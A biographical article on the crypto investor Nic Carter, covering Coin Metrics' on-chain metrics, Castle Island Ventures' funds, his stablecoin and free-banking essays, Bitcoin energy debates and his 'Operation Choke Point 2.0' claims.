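# Nic Carter: from crypto analyst to venture investor and commentator on AI

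## From philosophy student to Fidelity analyst and Coin Metrics founder

Nic Carter is an American investor and writer on cryptocurrency, a general partner (one of the people who run the fund and share in its profits) at the venture capital firm Castle Island Ventures, and a co-founder of the data company Coin Metrics. Carter's *About* page (2020, since updated) also lists a personal stake in CoreWeave, which rents out the graphics chips on which AI models run. Because he argues in public about where AI is heading, it helps to know what he invests in and how he became an investor.

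### Blockchains, mining and stablecoins

Most of Carter's work concerns blockchains. A blockchain is a shared public ledger of transactions. Many computers each keep a copy, and no central operator decides what goes into it. Bitcoin, which began in 2009, runs on the best-known one. Because no bank approves payments, the network uses a contest called proof of work to decide who may add the next batch of entries. Computers known as miners compete to find a number that solves a puzzle tied to the new batch. They can find it only by repeated guessing, and each guess uses a little electricity. The first miner to succeed adds the batch and collects newly issued bitcoin. To rewrite an old entry, someone would have to redo the work for its batch and every batch since, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

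Anyone can also read the ledger. Figures computed from its transactions are called on-chain data, and Coin Metrics originally set out to supply them.

Bitcoin's price swings widely. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to avoid that. Its issuer promises to redeem each one for a fixed sum, usually one US dollar, and holds reserves to do so. In a 2021 essay, republished in 2025 on his blog, *Stories by Nic Carter*, Carter compares stablecoins with the banknotes that Scotland's commercial banks issued between 1714 and 1844, which holders could redeem for coin. The banks generally held reserves equal to only 2–3% of what they owed, yet seldom failed. Carter credits this partly to rival banks, which collected each other's notes and presented them for payment all at once, and partly to owners' personal liability for losses. He suggests that stablecoin issuers copy the Scottish banks' private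 clearinghouse, which would give each member a reason to check the others' reserves. Carter acknowledges that the economist George Selgin has objected to the comparison.

### St Andrews and Edinburgh

The same essay is the fullest account of how Carter got into finance, though it is a memoir written some years later. He had studied philosophy for four years at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. In an interview for BreakerMag's *Don't Call Nic Carter a Bitcoin Maximalist* (2018), he said that ethical and political philosophy had helped him understand cryptocurrency more than anything he studied later. In his view, people who design a token network and want its users to govern it together face the social-contract problems of Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, and he was puzzled that the designers were mostly computer scientists. He also thought that John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which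 people design a society without knowing what place they will have in it, was a good test of how a new currency distributes its first coins.

In 2015 "or thereabouts", bored with journalism and publishing, Carter decided that finance would be more exciting and better paid. He had followed cryptocurrency since 2013 without writing about it publicly, and he hoped that some training would let him work "for Bitcoin". He chose a one-year master's degree in finance and investment at the University of Edinburgh. The title page of his dissertation gives the academic year as 2016/2017, so the course probably began in autumn 2016, a little later than the essay's date suggests.

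It taught him statistics and econometrics. Carter recalls that a statistics assignment made him want a large, cleaned-up store of data on many blockchains, and this idea became Coin Metrics. He is the only source for the assignment story, but the timing fits, since the company dates its start to early 2017, the middle of that academic year.

Carter's dissertation, *A Cross-Sectional Overview of Cryptoasset Governance and Implications for Investors* (2017), examined fifty token networks. He found that their governance was largely informal and opaque to investors, and that a small number of people controlled decisions and funding. He also compared the rights of token buyers with those of shareholders. His main criticism was of initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which start-ups raise money by selling digital tokens online. He later put his conclusion more bluntly to BreakerMag: "ICOs are selling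 you air, with no recourse whatsoever."

### The Fidelity post

Fidelity Investments, the Boston asset manager, had been looking into bitcoin and blockchains since late 2014. Matt Walsh, who worked on the project, recalled in Blockworks' *The Origin Story of Castle Island Ventures* that staff experimented with mining, tried out bitcoin in the company cafeterias and listed about 45 possible uses for blockchains. Around 2017 Walsh moved to Fidelity's venture capital side, where he teamed up with Carter. Carter told BreakerMag that he was surprised to be hired.

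The exact dates are unclear. In August 2018, Xconomy's *Fidelity Vets Launch Castle Island Ventures, a $30M Blockchain Fund* reported that the two had quit and formed the fund earlier that year. Carter's time at Fidelity is unlikely to have lasted much more than a year.

Walsh told Xconomy that Carter's job was investment research on cryptocurrencies and blockchain. Castle Island Ventures' staff biographies go further, calling him Fidelity's "first cryptoasset analyst" and adding that he "devised research perspectives on public blockchains", which anyone may read and join. The conference organiser SALT calls him the "first dedicated cryptoasset analyst" on its speaker page. Fidelity's notes to an episode of its own podcast, FCAT Crypto Brief's *Castle Island's Nic Carter on the Resiliency and Growth of Stablecoins* (2023), describe Carter as an alumnus and former crypto-asset analyst, without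 calling him the first. The claim is plausible, given how few people at large asset managers worked on crypto in 2017, but it comes from Carter's side. His research at Fidelity seems to have stayed inside the firm, since Fidelity is not among the nine outlets that his website lists as having carried his writing.

### What the raw ledger gets wrong

In *A new face, same vision*, a post from early 2019, Coin Metrics gave its founding question as "what is the economic significance of major public blockchains?" The question is hard to answer, even though every transaction is public, because of how Bitcoin stores money.

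A bitcoin wallet holds separate amounts of bitcoin, called unspent transaction outputs (UTXOs), rather than a single balance. Each comes from an earlier transaction and must be spent whole. Suppose a wallet holds one output of 10 bitcoin and its owner wants to pay somebody 1. Ignoring fees, the transaction uses up the 10 and creates two new outputs, 1 for the recipient and 9 that return to the payer as change. Adding up the outputs therefore gives 10 bitcoin, ten times the actual payment, and the ledger doesn't label which output is the change.

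Exchanges also inflate on-chain volume when they move customers' coins among their own wallets, as do services called mixers, which shuffle coins to hide where they came from. In *On the difficulty of estimating on-chain transaction volume*, Coin Metrics told its users that its own dollar figure "may be overstated by a factor of 5-10 or more". Counting transactions instead of adding up their value doesn't help much, because an exchange can pay many customers in a single transaction. Another early post, *On data and certainty*, compares this to guessing how many people are travelling by counting buses and motorcycles, when each bus might hold fifty.

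The project responded with a set of filters for Ethereum and for Bitcoin and its close relatives, which it launched in *Introducing our adjusted transaction volume estimates*. *Transfer Value*, the company's technical documentation, lists several. The calculation leaves out any output that returns to an address that helped fund the transaction, an exchange's reshuffling of coins in long-term storage, and clutter from early applications such as the gambling game Satoshi Dice. Some filters rely on educated guesses. If a transaction creates one output of exactly 1 bitcoin and another of 0.2561278, the calculation counts only the first, presumably because people tend to pay in round sums and the remainder is change.

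The filters miss some change because many users take it at a fresh address, which is good security practice. As stark points out in *What was Bitcoin's total transaction volume in 2021?*, a rule based on matching addresses cannot catch it. Still, the correction is large. Bitcoinist cites one analyst's estimate that bitcoin's lifetime volume is about $110.8 trillion raw and $40.2 trillion without change, a ratio of a little under three. That is well below the ratio in Coin Metrics' early warning, but removing change alone leaves in exchange and mixer traffic.

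### Realised capitalisation

The project's best-known measure, realised capitalisation, deals with a different distortion. Journalists and traders usually value a cryptocurrency by its market capitalisation, which is the number of coins in existence times the latest price. The method comes from the stock market, where someone keeps track of every share, but nobody can reissue a bitcoin whose owner has lost the key. Coin Metrics' *Introducing Realized Capitalization*, posted on 14 December 2018, estimates that roughly 15% of the bitcoin supply is permanently lost. Market capitalisation counts those lost coins at full price.

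Realised capitalisation values each coin at the price when it last moved:

realised capitalisation = sum over all coins of (amount × price when that amount last moved)

The post gives the example of a currency with 10 coins that trades at $10, so its market capitalisation is $100. Of those coins, 8.3 last moved in 2009, when the price was zero, 1.2 in 2011 at $1, and 0.5 recently at $10. The realised capitalisation is $0 + $1.20 + $5.00 = $6.20. The gap was far smaller for Bitcoin. In September 2018 the team calculated its realised capitalisation as $88 billion, against a market capitalisation of $115 billion.

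Realised capitalisation does not distinguish lost coins from coins whose owners have left them alone for years. If Bitcoin's anonymous creator still held the early coins (700,000 to a million of them) and meant to spend them, the measure would have valued them at nothing. It also gives odd results for currencies that seldom change hands. A price spike sends coins to exchanges and raises the figure, which then stays high after trading dries up.

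Ethereum and similar systems pose a harder problem because they keep running balances, and a balance has no single date on which it last moved. The post gives the example of an imaginary account that holds 970 units and has a market value of $145,500. The account is worth $194,000 if priced at its last movement of any kind, and $1,164,000 if priced at its last outgoing payment. A third method, which treats each incoming payment as a separate coin and spends the largest first, gives $1,025,000. When the post appeared, Coin Metrics offered the measure only for Bitcoin-like currencies.

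Sources differ on who invented realised capitalisation. Spark's *Realized Capitalization*, published by a payments company, credits Carter and Antoine Le Calvez and dates the first public showing to a conference in Riga on 23 September 2018. According to Coin Metrics' own post, written within three months of the conference, the bitcoin commentator Pierre Rochard asked for a market capitalisation weighted by historical prices, someone passed on the request, and Le Calvez, an engineer on the project, worked out the method and chose the name. The person who passed on the request may have been Carter. The Coin Metrics post is the earlier account and the better evidence, and it does not credit Carter with any part in the invention.

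The measure caught on. The rival data firm Glassnode describes it as an estimate of what holders as a group paid for their coins, and analysts compare it with the market price to judge whether bitcoin looks expensive or cheap. In 2026, Blockworks researchers were still making this comparison, putting bitcoin 18% above a "realized price" of $53,000. Academics use this kind of figure too. Llanos (2026) observes in *Open Bitcoin Metrics* that Bitcoin research relies increasingly on on-chain indicators.

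### From side project to sale

Coin Metrics' *A new face, same vision* dates the company's founding to "early 2017", and its 2020 funding announcement names the creators as Carter and Aleksei Nokhrin, a software engineer. *Uncovering Value with Digital Asset Data*, from Fidelity's crypto arm, Fidelity Digital Assets, also gives 2017. However, a profile of Carter at The Block, a crypto news site, says he founded the company with Matt Walsh in 2018. Xconomy's August 2018 report on the new fund credited Coin Metrics to Carter alone, and Castle Island lists Walsh only as a former member of its board. The profile most likely confuses the founding of Coin Metrics with that of Castle Island, which Carter and Walsh founded in 2018. Coin Metrics became a commercial company that same year, and both men later sat on its board.

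For its first year or so, the project had no commercial aim. Carter recalled in Coin Metrics' *Commitment to Our Vision* that donations and the founders' own money paid for it. The site carried no advertising, and the team turned down paid offers to build data pages for ICOs. The team published its code and methods so that others could reproduce the numbers, and it uncovered hidden inflation in the supply of the cryptocurrency Bitcoin Private.

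By October 2018 Carter had told BreakerMag that Castle Island would "incubate" Coin Metrics as a start-up. Tim Rice, who had sold data to financial markets for some 30 years, joined as chief executive in November with the title of co-founder. The trade directory CryptoSlate lists five co-founders, including Rice, Nokhrin and Carter, who chaired the board. The company added price data and indexes to its on-chain figures. Carter complained in CoinDesk's *Fidelity Joins $1.9 Million Round in Blockchain Data Startup Coin Metrics* (2019) that existing price services treated all exchanges alike, including those that faked their volume by trading with themselves.

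Coin Metrics raised $57.9 million over four rounds:

| Round | Announced | Sum | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | February 2019 | $1.9 million | Castle Island Ventures |
| Series A | March 2020 | $6 million | Highland Capital Partners |
| Series B | May 2021 | $15 million | Goldman Sachs |
| Series C | April 2022 | $35 million | Acrew Capital and BNY Mellon |

Carter was both chairman of the company and a partner in the fund that led its seed round. Fidelity, his former employer, also invested in that round and in all three later ones.

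The company seldom named its customers. In 2020 it mentioned contracts with asset managers, investment banks, hedge funds and crypto exchanges. Its Series B announcement (Coin Metrics, 2021) names three users of its indexes: Fidelity, Osprey Funds and the crypto lender BlockFi. Fidelity and BlockFi also invested in that round, which makes the list weaker evidence of outside demand. Broader use is better documented. Goldman Sachs passes the data on to its own clients through a service it describes in Goldman Sachs' *Coin Metrics*, and Coin Metrics counts more than 21,000 weekly users of its data feed and over 650 citations in Google Scholar. Part of the data stayed free throughout. The day after the Series B announcement, Carter wrote that free access was "the entire reason Coin Metrics exists".

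On 16 July 2025 Talos, a New York company that makes trading software for institutions dealing in digital assets, announced that it would buy Coin Metrics, its largest acquisition to date. Talos did not give a price. Schwartz (2025), in the Fortune report *Crypto infrastructure giant Talos acquires Coin Metrics for more than $100 million*, attributes the figure to one unnamed source. Talks had begun only about four months earlier, though Talos's chief executive, Anton Katz, said he had been friendly with the Coin Metrics leadership since both companies started. Fidelity and BNY had invested in both companies.

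## Castle Island Ventures and what it invests in

Castle Island Ventures, which had led Coin Metrics' seed round, also cashed in its holding when the company was sold. Carter and Matt Walsh were the firm's only founders. In 2018 they left Fidelity's offices in Boston for Kendall Square in Cambridge, and that August they announced a first fund of $30 million. The fund was small even for a new field. Xconomy put the latest crypto fund of Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley venture firm, at $300 million.

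### The firm and its funds

Castle Island bought shares in start-ups at a time when many crypto funds bought tokens. This fits the complaint in Carter's dissertation that token buyers lack the rights of shareholders. The firm's agreements with investors also allowed it to buy and hold bitcoin and ether, but Walsh told Xconomy that this was not a big focus. The firm wanted "picks and shovels" companies, such as those that store digital assets safely or make them easier to use. Carter later gave a commercial reason as well, telling CoinDesk in *Nic Carter's Castle Island Ventures Raises $250M for Third Crypto Fund* (2022) that potential investors in a crypto fund often understand shares better than token sales.

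Raising the first fund was hard. Walsh told Blockworks that people were "openly hostile" to the idea that bitcoin deserved any attention. The firm wrote first cheques of $250,000 to $1 million and backed 20 companies from that fund. Dave Balter, chief executive of the data company Flipside Crypto, was one of the fund's known early investors, and Flipside was the first company it backed.

| Fund | Made public | Size |
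|---|---|---|
| I | August 2018 | $30 million |
| II | February 2021 | $50 million |
| III | February 2022 | $250 million |
| IV | October 2025, in a regulatory filing | Not stated |

Castle Island Ventures described its third fund's backers only by type: endowments, foundations, asset managers, insurers, family offices and funds that invest in other funds. ONE's *Castle Island Ventures*, a database entry, lists two investors in the firm's funds, L1 Digital and NG DB MT Alternative Investments Fund, without specifying which fund they invested in or how much. AUM13F's *Castle Island Management LLC*, which compiles data from American regulators, puts the assets of the third fund's two vehicles at $171.3 million and $117.4 million. The total is somewhat more than the announced sum, perhaps because of late commitments or gains in value.

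Details of the fourth fund are less clear. A filing by Castle Island Ventures (2025) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission covers a feeder, a vehicle that collects money from some of the investors and passes it to the main fund. The filing lists the size as "Indefinite" and shows no sales as of 30 October 2025. The firm's list of announcements has no entry for a fourth fund.

The same filing names Walsh, Carter and Sean Judge as running the fund's general partner. Judge came from Highland Capital Partners, which led Coin Metrics' Series A. Ria Bhutoria, another former Fidelity employee, became a general partner in 2022 but no longer appears on the firm's team page. The page now lists Rich Sgalardi, a former hedge fund investor, as the fourth partner. Gus Coldebella, the chief legal officer, previously held the same job at Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC.

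### What a general partner earns

Outside investors, called limited partners, supply most of a venture fund's money. The general partners choose the investments. They charge a yearly management fee, which covers salaries and rent and is due whether or not the investments do well, and they keep a share of any profit, known as carried interest. Customary rates are 2% a year and 20% of profits. Castle Island's rates are not public, and in its 2025 filing the firm says only that the general partner or an affiliate "may be entitled to receive a management fee".

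Suppose a $250 million fund charges the usual rates for ten years and, unlike many funds, never lowers its fee.

fees = 2% × $250 million × 10 = $50 million

That leaves $200 million to invest. If the partners sell the holdings for $750 million, the investors first get back the $250 million they put in.

profit = $750 million − $250 million = $500 million

carried interest = 20% × $500 million = $100 million

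The investors keep the other $400 million of profit. If the holdings sell for only $200 million, the partners earn no carried interest and the investors lose $50 million, but the firm has still collected its fees. The partners divide the carried interest, and Carter's share is not public. Still, he stands to earn much more if crypto companies become valuable than if they merely survive, which is relevant when reading his essays about crypto.

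### The case for "cryptodollars"

*Cryptodollars* (2020), a Castle Island Ventures white paper by Carter and Walsh, is the firm's fullest early statement of its beliefs. The firm's website dates it to June 2020, though some of its figures are from 1 July and Carter's *Papers* page (2020, since updated) gives July. The title is a play on "eurodollars", dollar deposits in banks outside the United States.

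Traders first used stablecoins to get out of volatile coins without going back to a bank. Carter and Walsh argued that the tokens had outgrown this use. Someone with a smartphone in a country with high inflation could hold dollars without an American bank account. People can send each other the tokens on a blockchain without the issuer's approval for each payment. The issuer checks the identity of customers who buy tokens from it or redeem them, but most users buy theirs on an exchange and never deal with the issuer. Issuers can freeze the tokens at an address, though in 2020 they seldom did.

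The supply of stablecoins had grown from almost nothing in early 2017 to more than $11 billion. A typical stablecoin changed hands on the blockchain 30 to 60 times a year, compared with 4 to 10 times for bitcoin or ether. This suggested that people were using stablecoins to pay and settle debts as well as to save. Nearly 97% of the supply tracked the US dollar.

Carter and Walsh acknowledged that the largest risk was reliance on a single token, Tether, which made up 84% of the supply. Its issuer was still in litigation with New York's attorney general, who alleged that Bitfinex, a related exchange, had lost about $850 million and used Tether's reserves to hide the loss. They also doubted that regulators would keep tolerating payments between unidentified people.

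The paper also served the firm's business. Much of its data came from Coin Metrics, and the heads of three portfolio companies endorsed it, with their connection to the firm disclosed. Carter and Walsh pointed out that investors cannot profit from holding most stablecoins, since a token bought for a dollar is supposed to stay worth a dollar. To profit from stablecoins, a venture fund therefore has to invest in the companies that issue, store, lend or move them.

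The firm has continued to study stablecoins. In 2024 it published a study of 2,500 people in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria, produced with Visa and the investment firm Brevan Howard Digital. A 2025 study used data from 31 payment businesses to estimate how much money moves through stablecoins.

### Lessons from Scotland

Over the longer term, Carter and Walsh expected a more radical change, a return to "free banking", in which private banks compete to issue money without a central bank. Their model was Scotland before 1844. *Scotland, Free Banking, and Stablecoins* (Carter, 2021) develops the comparison in more detail. It uses England as a control case because the two economies were linked and faced similar shocks, but England had the Bank of England and a heavily restricted banking system.

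Scottish banks paid no interest on their notes, so they profited for as long as the notes stayed in circulation. That gave them a reason to issue more notes than they could safely redeem in gold and silver coin. Rival banks were the first check on this. The Royal Bank of Scotland hired "note pickers" to collect the Bank of Scotland's notes, turn up together at that bank's counter and demand gold. Carter calls this an institutionalised bank run.

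Banks also developed a calmer method. They accepted each other's notes from depositors, who would have complained otherwise, and in the 1760s pairs of banks began swapping the notes they had collected. In 1771 the main Edinburgh banks formed a clearinghouse, where members settled only the differences. If one bank held £10,000 of a rival's notes and the rival held £7,000 of the first bank's notes, the rival owed £3,000 in coin. If a bank issued too many notes, they would pile up at the clearinghouse and its coin would drain away, which gave the other members an early warning.

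Bank owners also risked their own fortunes. When the Ayr Bank collapsed in 1772 after lending too freely, its partners had to repay creditors in full, which took about 20 years and ruined several landowners. Until Parliament banned the practice in 1765, some notes carried an "option clause" that let a bank delay redemption for a set period if it paid the holder interest.

Carter proposes a clearinghouse for stablecoins that would link exchanges that accept each other's tokens. It could require issuers such as Tether to show the other members what backs their coins. He suggests that issuers could also adopt an option clause, or promise each holder a proportional share of the reserves so that nobody gains by cashing out first. He doesn't discuss the risk that a share of the reserves could fall below a dollar, even though people want stablecoins because they hold steady at a dollar.

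### Selgin's objection

George Selgin, an economist who specialises in free banking, thought it unwise to draw parallels between stablecoins and the old banknotes. In *The Fable of the Cats* (2021), written for the Cato Institute, he pointed out that stablecoins differ from banknotes in more than being digital, and that they differ greatly from one another. His view matters particularly here because Carter and Walsh took their definition of free banking from a 1994 article by Selgin and Lawrence White.

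Selgin was mainly criticising central bankers' comparison of stablecoin issuers to the "wildcat" banks of the United States before the Civil War, which supposedly flooded the country with nearly worthless notes. *Fable of wildcat banking in US* (Agrawal, 2021) summarises his article as arguing that only some American banks deserved the name. Carter's 2021 essay mentions Selgin's objection only in a parenthesis, without answering it, and later cites the same article as proof that central bankers get the history wrong. But if banknotes are a poor guide to stablecoins, we can learn little about stablecoins from either Scotland's success or America's failures.

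The closest thing to an answer is in the 2020 white paper, which concedes two major differences between stablecoins and the Scottish banks. Most stablecoins are backed by dollars held in the ordinary banking system, and their issuers generally aim to keep full reserves, while the Scottish banks lent most of their money out. Note pickers and clearinghouses restrained banks whose coin covered only a few per cent of what they owed. An issuer with a dollar in reserve for every token has a different weakness, since holders must trust that the dollar is there.

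Scottish free banks also differed from stablecoin issuers in their shareholders' personal liability. Gorton and Zhang (2024), two critics of private money, class the Scottish banks' money as having circulated with unlimited liability. Shareholders of a modern issuer don't normally face unlimited liability, and Carter praises the rule but doesn't propose it for stablecoins.

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, provides for stablecoins backed one for one by dollars, Treasury bills and similar assets, according to Econlib's *Stable/Genius*. In *Stablecoins are private money. There's nothing wrong with that*, Carter blames the American failures on state rules that forced banks to hold poor collateral and stopped them from opening branches across a wide area. He argues that neither problem applies to stablecoins under the new law. This is a good reply to the wildcat comparison,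 but it weakens his use of Scotland as an example. The "key lesson" of his 2021 essay was that lightly regulated finance can work, but much of the safety of the stablecoins he now defends comes from a legal reserve requirement.

Scotland's later history supports the same conclusion. Commercial banks there still issue notes, and according to the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026), strict backing rules have kept those notes safe for more than a century, after "a history of instability". Gorton and Zhang (2025) are less reassured by the American law, and the subtitle of *May a Thousand Stablecoins Bloom* predicts "a Crisis or Two Along the Way". The white paper's more radical forecast has not come true. Carter and Walsh imagined private money backed by cryptocurrencies instead of gold, a design that accounted for 1.7% of the supply in 2020, but American law has favoured government debt and bank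 dollars.

### Successes and a failure

One of Castle Island's bets on this thesis, a first-fund investment in the crypto lender BlockFi, went badly. BlockFi's chief executive, Zac Prince, explained in the white paper that customers could earn interest on stablecoins or borrow them. BlockFi resembled a free bank more than most stablecoin issuers did, because it lent out customers' deposits and had no government deposit insurance. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, weeks after the exchange FTX collapsed.

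Established companies bought other Castle Island holdings. The exchange operator Cboe bought ErisX, a trading platform from the first fund. Ripple, a crypto payments company, bought the broker Hidden Road, and Modern Treasury, which makes payment software, bought Beam. Startupim's *Castle Island Ventures*, an entry in a deal database, reports that the stablecoin issuer Paxos paid $100 million in November 2025 for Fordefi, which makes digital wallets for institutions. These purchases don't show how much Castle Island made, because that depends on what it paid for its stakes and how large they were.

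Two current holdings follow directly from the 2020 paper. Félix Pago, which handles remittances to Latin America, raised $200 million in September 2026, according to Briter's *Castle Island Ventures*. Cyclops sells tools that let payment processors add stablecoins to their existing systems, according to DefiLlama. The firm also invests outside payments, for instance in Project Eleven, which works on protecting blockchains from quantum computers.

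In spring 2026 Carter said on Threadguy Live's *How AGI Might Break Crypto Forever* that his "day job is still crypto" and that he spent most of his time on stablecoins. He said they were maybe "not the sexiest thing to write about", but Castle Island was still investing actively, and he disputed that crypto had run out of deals. He thought about AI in his free time. His stake in CoreWeave and his new board seat at RoboStrategy, a fund that holds shares in robotics companies, are personal and separate from Castle Island. Outside the firm, he also advises a company called StablecoinX. He lists among his beliefs that it is "absolutely imperative that we restore the private issuance of currency".

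## Essays, podcast and public disputes over Bitcoin and banking

Carter is known mostly for his writing, which he does alongside his job at the fund. He began posting about Bitcoin on Twitter, now X, in 2017 and published longer pieces on the blogging site Medium. By 2020 he was a columnist at CoinDesk. He started a newsletter, *Murmurations*, whose first host has since closed, and he now writes on Substack. His best-known political piece appeared in 2023 in Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication run by Mike Solana. He and Walsh also host a podcast, *On The Brink*.

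Carter is less keen on other people's shows. In early 2026 he said on *Nic Carter*, an episode of The Delphi Podcast, that he had given up podcasts and television because he could be more precise in writing, though he appeared on at least two more podcasts that spring. On one of them, Threadguy Live, he said that his X account had grown from 400,000 to 500,000 followers "for no reason". He suspected that many of the new followers were bots, so the larger figure probably overstates his audience. He asked listeners to follow him on Substack instead, complaining that nobody read him there.

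### Bitcoin's electricity

Carter was involved in the argument over Bitcoin's energy use by May 2019, as a reviewer of *Estimating Bitcoin Electricity Use* (Koomey 2019). The report describes common mistakes in such estimates and gives some simple rules for avoiding them. Coin Center, a crypto advocacy group, paid for it.

A year later, in *The Last Word on Bitcoin's Energy Consumption*, Carter (2020) complained that calculations about the energy mix had crowded out the most important questions. One is whether Bitcoin is worth any electricity at all, since anyone who sees no use for it will think all the electricity it uses is wasted. Another is where the power comes from. Electricity is expensive to move over long distances, and many miners then worked near dams in south-western China that produced more power in the wet season than the grid could use. Carter also pointed out that most of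 the energy goes into issuing new coins, and that Bitcoin's rules halve the rate of issue about every four years.

The point about issuance is weaker than it looks. Miners won't for long spend more on power than they earn, so their income sets a rough ceiling on consumption. When the essay appeared they received about 900 new bitcoin a day. Take a price of $10,000 and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and ignore fees and the cost of machines:

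daily income = 900 × $10,000 = $9 million

most electricity that buys = $9 million ÷ $0.05 = 180 million kWh a day, or about 66 terawatt-hours a year

Halving the number of new bitcoin lowers this ceiling unless the price at least doubles. In early December 2026, miners received about 450 new bitcoin a day, worth $21 million at around $47,000 each, so their budget had more than doubled despite a halving. The point about Chinese dams also soon became outdated, because China expelled its miners in 2021.

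That year Carter and Ross Stevens, the founder of the bitcoin company NYDIG, wrote a fuller study, *Bitcoin Net Zero*, which NYDIG published. They estimated that mining used 62 terawatt-hours in 2020 and caused 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, about 0.1% of the world total. Carter told ETF Trends that the paper measured past consumption and emissions, then projected them under "various simplifying assumptions". The study also discussed why people in emerging markets might want Bitcoin, which American investors with a stable currency often fail to see.

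The White House science office was more concerned than Carter, estimating in September 2022 that crypto accounted for 0.9% to 1.7% of American electricity use. It suggested that Congress might consider limiting or banning energy-intensive mining if milder measures failed. These figures don't contradict Carter's, because mining can produce a small share of world emissions and still put a noticeable load on one country's grid.

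Defenders of Bitcoin often answer that banks use more energy. Fix (2024), a political economist, calls that comparison meaningless because global finance is vastly larger, and compares energy per unit of circulating currency instead. Ethereum's move away from proof of work in September 2022 is more awkward for Carter. Ethereum now chooses who adds entries from people who have put up coins as a deposit, which uses very little power. Somebody can therefore agree with Carter that a blockchain is useful and still ask why Bitcoin needs so much electricity. The usual answer is that proof of work is more secure or fairer, which is a different argument from the one about surplus hydropower.

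Carter did have a point about the quality of the numbers. In August 2023 the University of Cambridge revised its widely quoted index of Bitcoin's consumption, and Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, acknowledged that it had at times been too high. Carter's own tone had hardened by then. When the New York Times published an article on mining, he accused it of "Climate Lysenkoism", after the Soviet agronomist whose false theories had Stalin's backing. CoinDesk's *A Point-by-Point Rebuttal of the Most Recent Bitcoin Environmental FUD*, a podcast reading of his reply, summarises his complaint as false data and debunked sources. ("FUD" is short for fear, uncertainty and doubt.)

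No federal ban on mining followed, and Congress did not pass the 30% tax on miners' electricity that the Biden administration proposed in 2023. Carter had a financial interest in the outcome. His website lists personal stakes in Lancium and Aspen Creek Digital, two companies that have been involved in bitcoin mining.

### The break with the maximalists

Carter's work on energy made him popular with Bitcoin maximalists, who hold that Bitcoin is the only worthwhile cryptocurrency. But he had rejected that label in the 2018 BreakerMag interview, and his 2020 white paper with Walsh was about dollar tokens, many of which run on Ethereum.

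The quarrel began in June 2022, when Carter tweeted that his fund was backing a start-up called Dynamic. According to CoinDesk (2022), Dynamic's product was for wallets on the Ethereum and Solana blockchains. Bitcoin maximalists attacked him, and he replied on Medium. The Crypto Wrap's *bitcoin maximalism is dead long live bitcoin maximalism* (2022) quotes his claim that "an awful sickness" pervaded the Bitcoin world. He blamed a small and shrinking group, mostly newcomers, who had made Bitcoin "their entire personality", and said that most Bitcoiners were normal, good people. He also wrote that bitcoin was still the only base-layer asset he liked as an investment.

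He then opened a three-hour audio room on Twitter called "Nic Carter vs the plebs" ("plebs" is what ordinary Bitcoiners call themselves). According to Protos' *Nic Carter rejects Bitcoin maximalism, embraces Ethereum*, the developer and author Jimmy Song told Carter he misunderstood decentralisation and was wrong about digital collectibles and about lending and trading on blockchains. Samson Mow, another prominent Bitcoiner, said the investment was nothing to be proud of.

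Song made the better objection. A maximalist can say that other blockchains depend on small groups of insiders, and Carter's own dissertation had found much the same. Carter's post was mainly about how maximalists behave. The Crypto Wrap asks whether the problem is the movement itself or only a fringe of it, and complaints about rudeness can't settle that.

The charge that he had hidden these investments was weaker. In *what toxic bitcoin maximalism means to onlookers*, a sympathetic Bitcoiner wrote in Bitcoin Magazine that Carter had talked about them quite openly. That summer he told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (*Transcript: The Bitcoin VC Who Just Infuriated The Bitcoin World*) that he still considered himself a Bitcoiner. The row doesn't seem to have hurt his standing elsewhere, and CoinDesk put him on its list of the year's most influential people in crypto.

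By 2026 Carter was arguing on Substack that the Bitcoin maximalists' predictions had failed. He compared the maximalists with the Seventh-day Adventists, whose movement grew out of a failed prophecy and survived it.

### "Operation Choke Point 2.0"

In *Operation Choke Point 2.0 Is Underway, And Crypto Is In Its Crosshairs* (February 2023), Carter claimed that the Biden administration was using bank regulators to cut crypto firms off from the banking system. The name refers to a Justice Department programme that began in 2013 and pressured banks to drop lawful but disfavoured businesses, such as payday lenders. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, at one point listed 30 industries for banks to avoid.

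Carter's main evidence was a list of twelve dated events from the previous two months. Signature Bank, one of the most active in crypto, said in December that it would cut its crypto deposits to $10 billion, from a peak of $23 billion. On 3 January three bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) jointly warned banks about crypto. Metropolitan Commercial Bank closed its crypto business six days later. On 27 January the Fed rejected a two-year-old application from Custodia, a Wyoming bank set up to hold crypto alongside dollars. The Fed also adopted a policy, without public consultation, that discouraged banks from holding cryptoassets or issuing stablecoins.

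Carter acknowledged that none of this banned banks from having crypto customers, but he argued that a ban wasn't necessary to deter them. A bank that examiners regard as high risk pays more for deposit insurance, can overdraw less at the Fed, faces limits on its other business and may find it harder to buy competitors. Most banks would decide that a few crypto accounts weren't worth the trouble.

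In their defence, the regulators had said in the January statement that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any particular class of customer. Their warning was mainly about banks that hold crypto themselves or issue tokens on public networks. Carter tended to conflate these activities with serving crypto companies, although a regulator could reasonably oppose a bank speculating in bitcoin and have no objection to it handling a crypto company's payroll.

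Banks also had their own reasons to leave crypto. FTX had just collapsed, and Silvergate, the best-known crypto bank, had lost about 70% of its deposits in the run that followed. Carter offered Silvergate's survival as evidence that crypto's troubles had not spread to the banks, but about a month later the bank announced it would close. One of the letters on his list, which criticized Silvergate over its business with FTX, came from Elizabeth Warren and two Republican senators. The Republicans' involvement fits poorly with the idea of a plan run by the administration.

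In March 2023, New York's regulator closed Signature during a wider banking panic and said the decision had nothing to do with crypto. But Barney Frank, a former Democratic congressman on Signature's board, said regulators had wanted to send an anti-crypto message.

The claim spread much further in November 2024, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that about 30 technology founders had lost their bank accounts in four years. Other founders then described their own cases, many for the first time, according to Pirate Wires (2024). Critics replied that the consumer protection agency Andreessen had blamed was trying to stop debanking. Carter responded within days that this was a separate question from whether debanking had happened. In December, he and Austin Campbell wrote an article in Fortune calling for an end to debanking.

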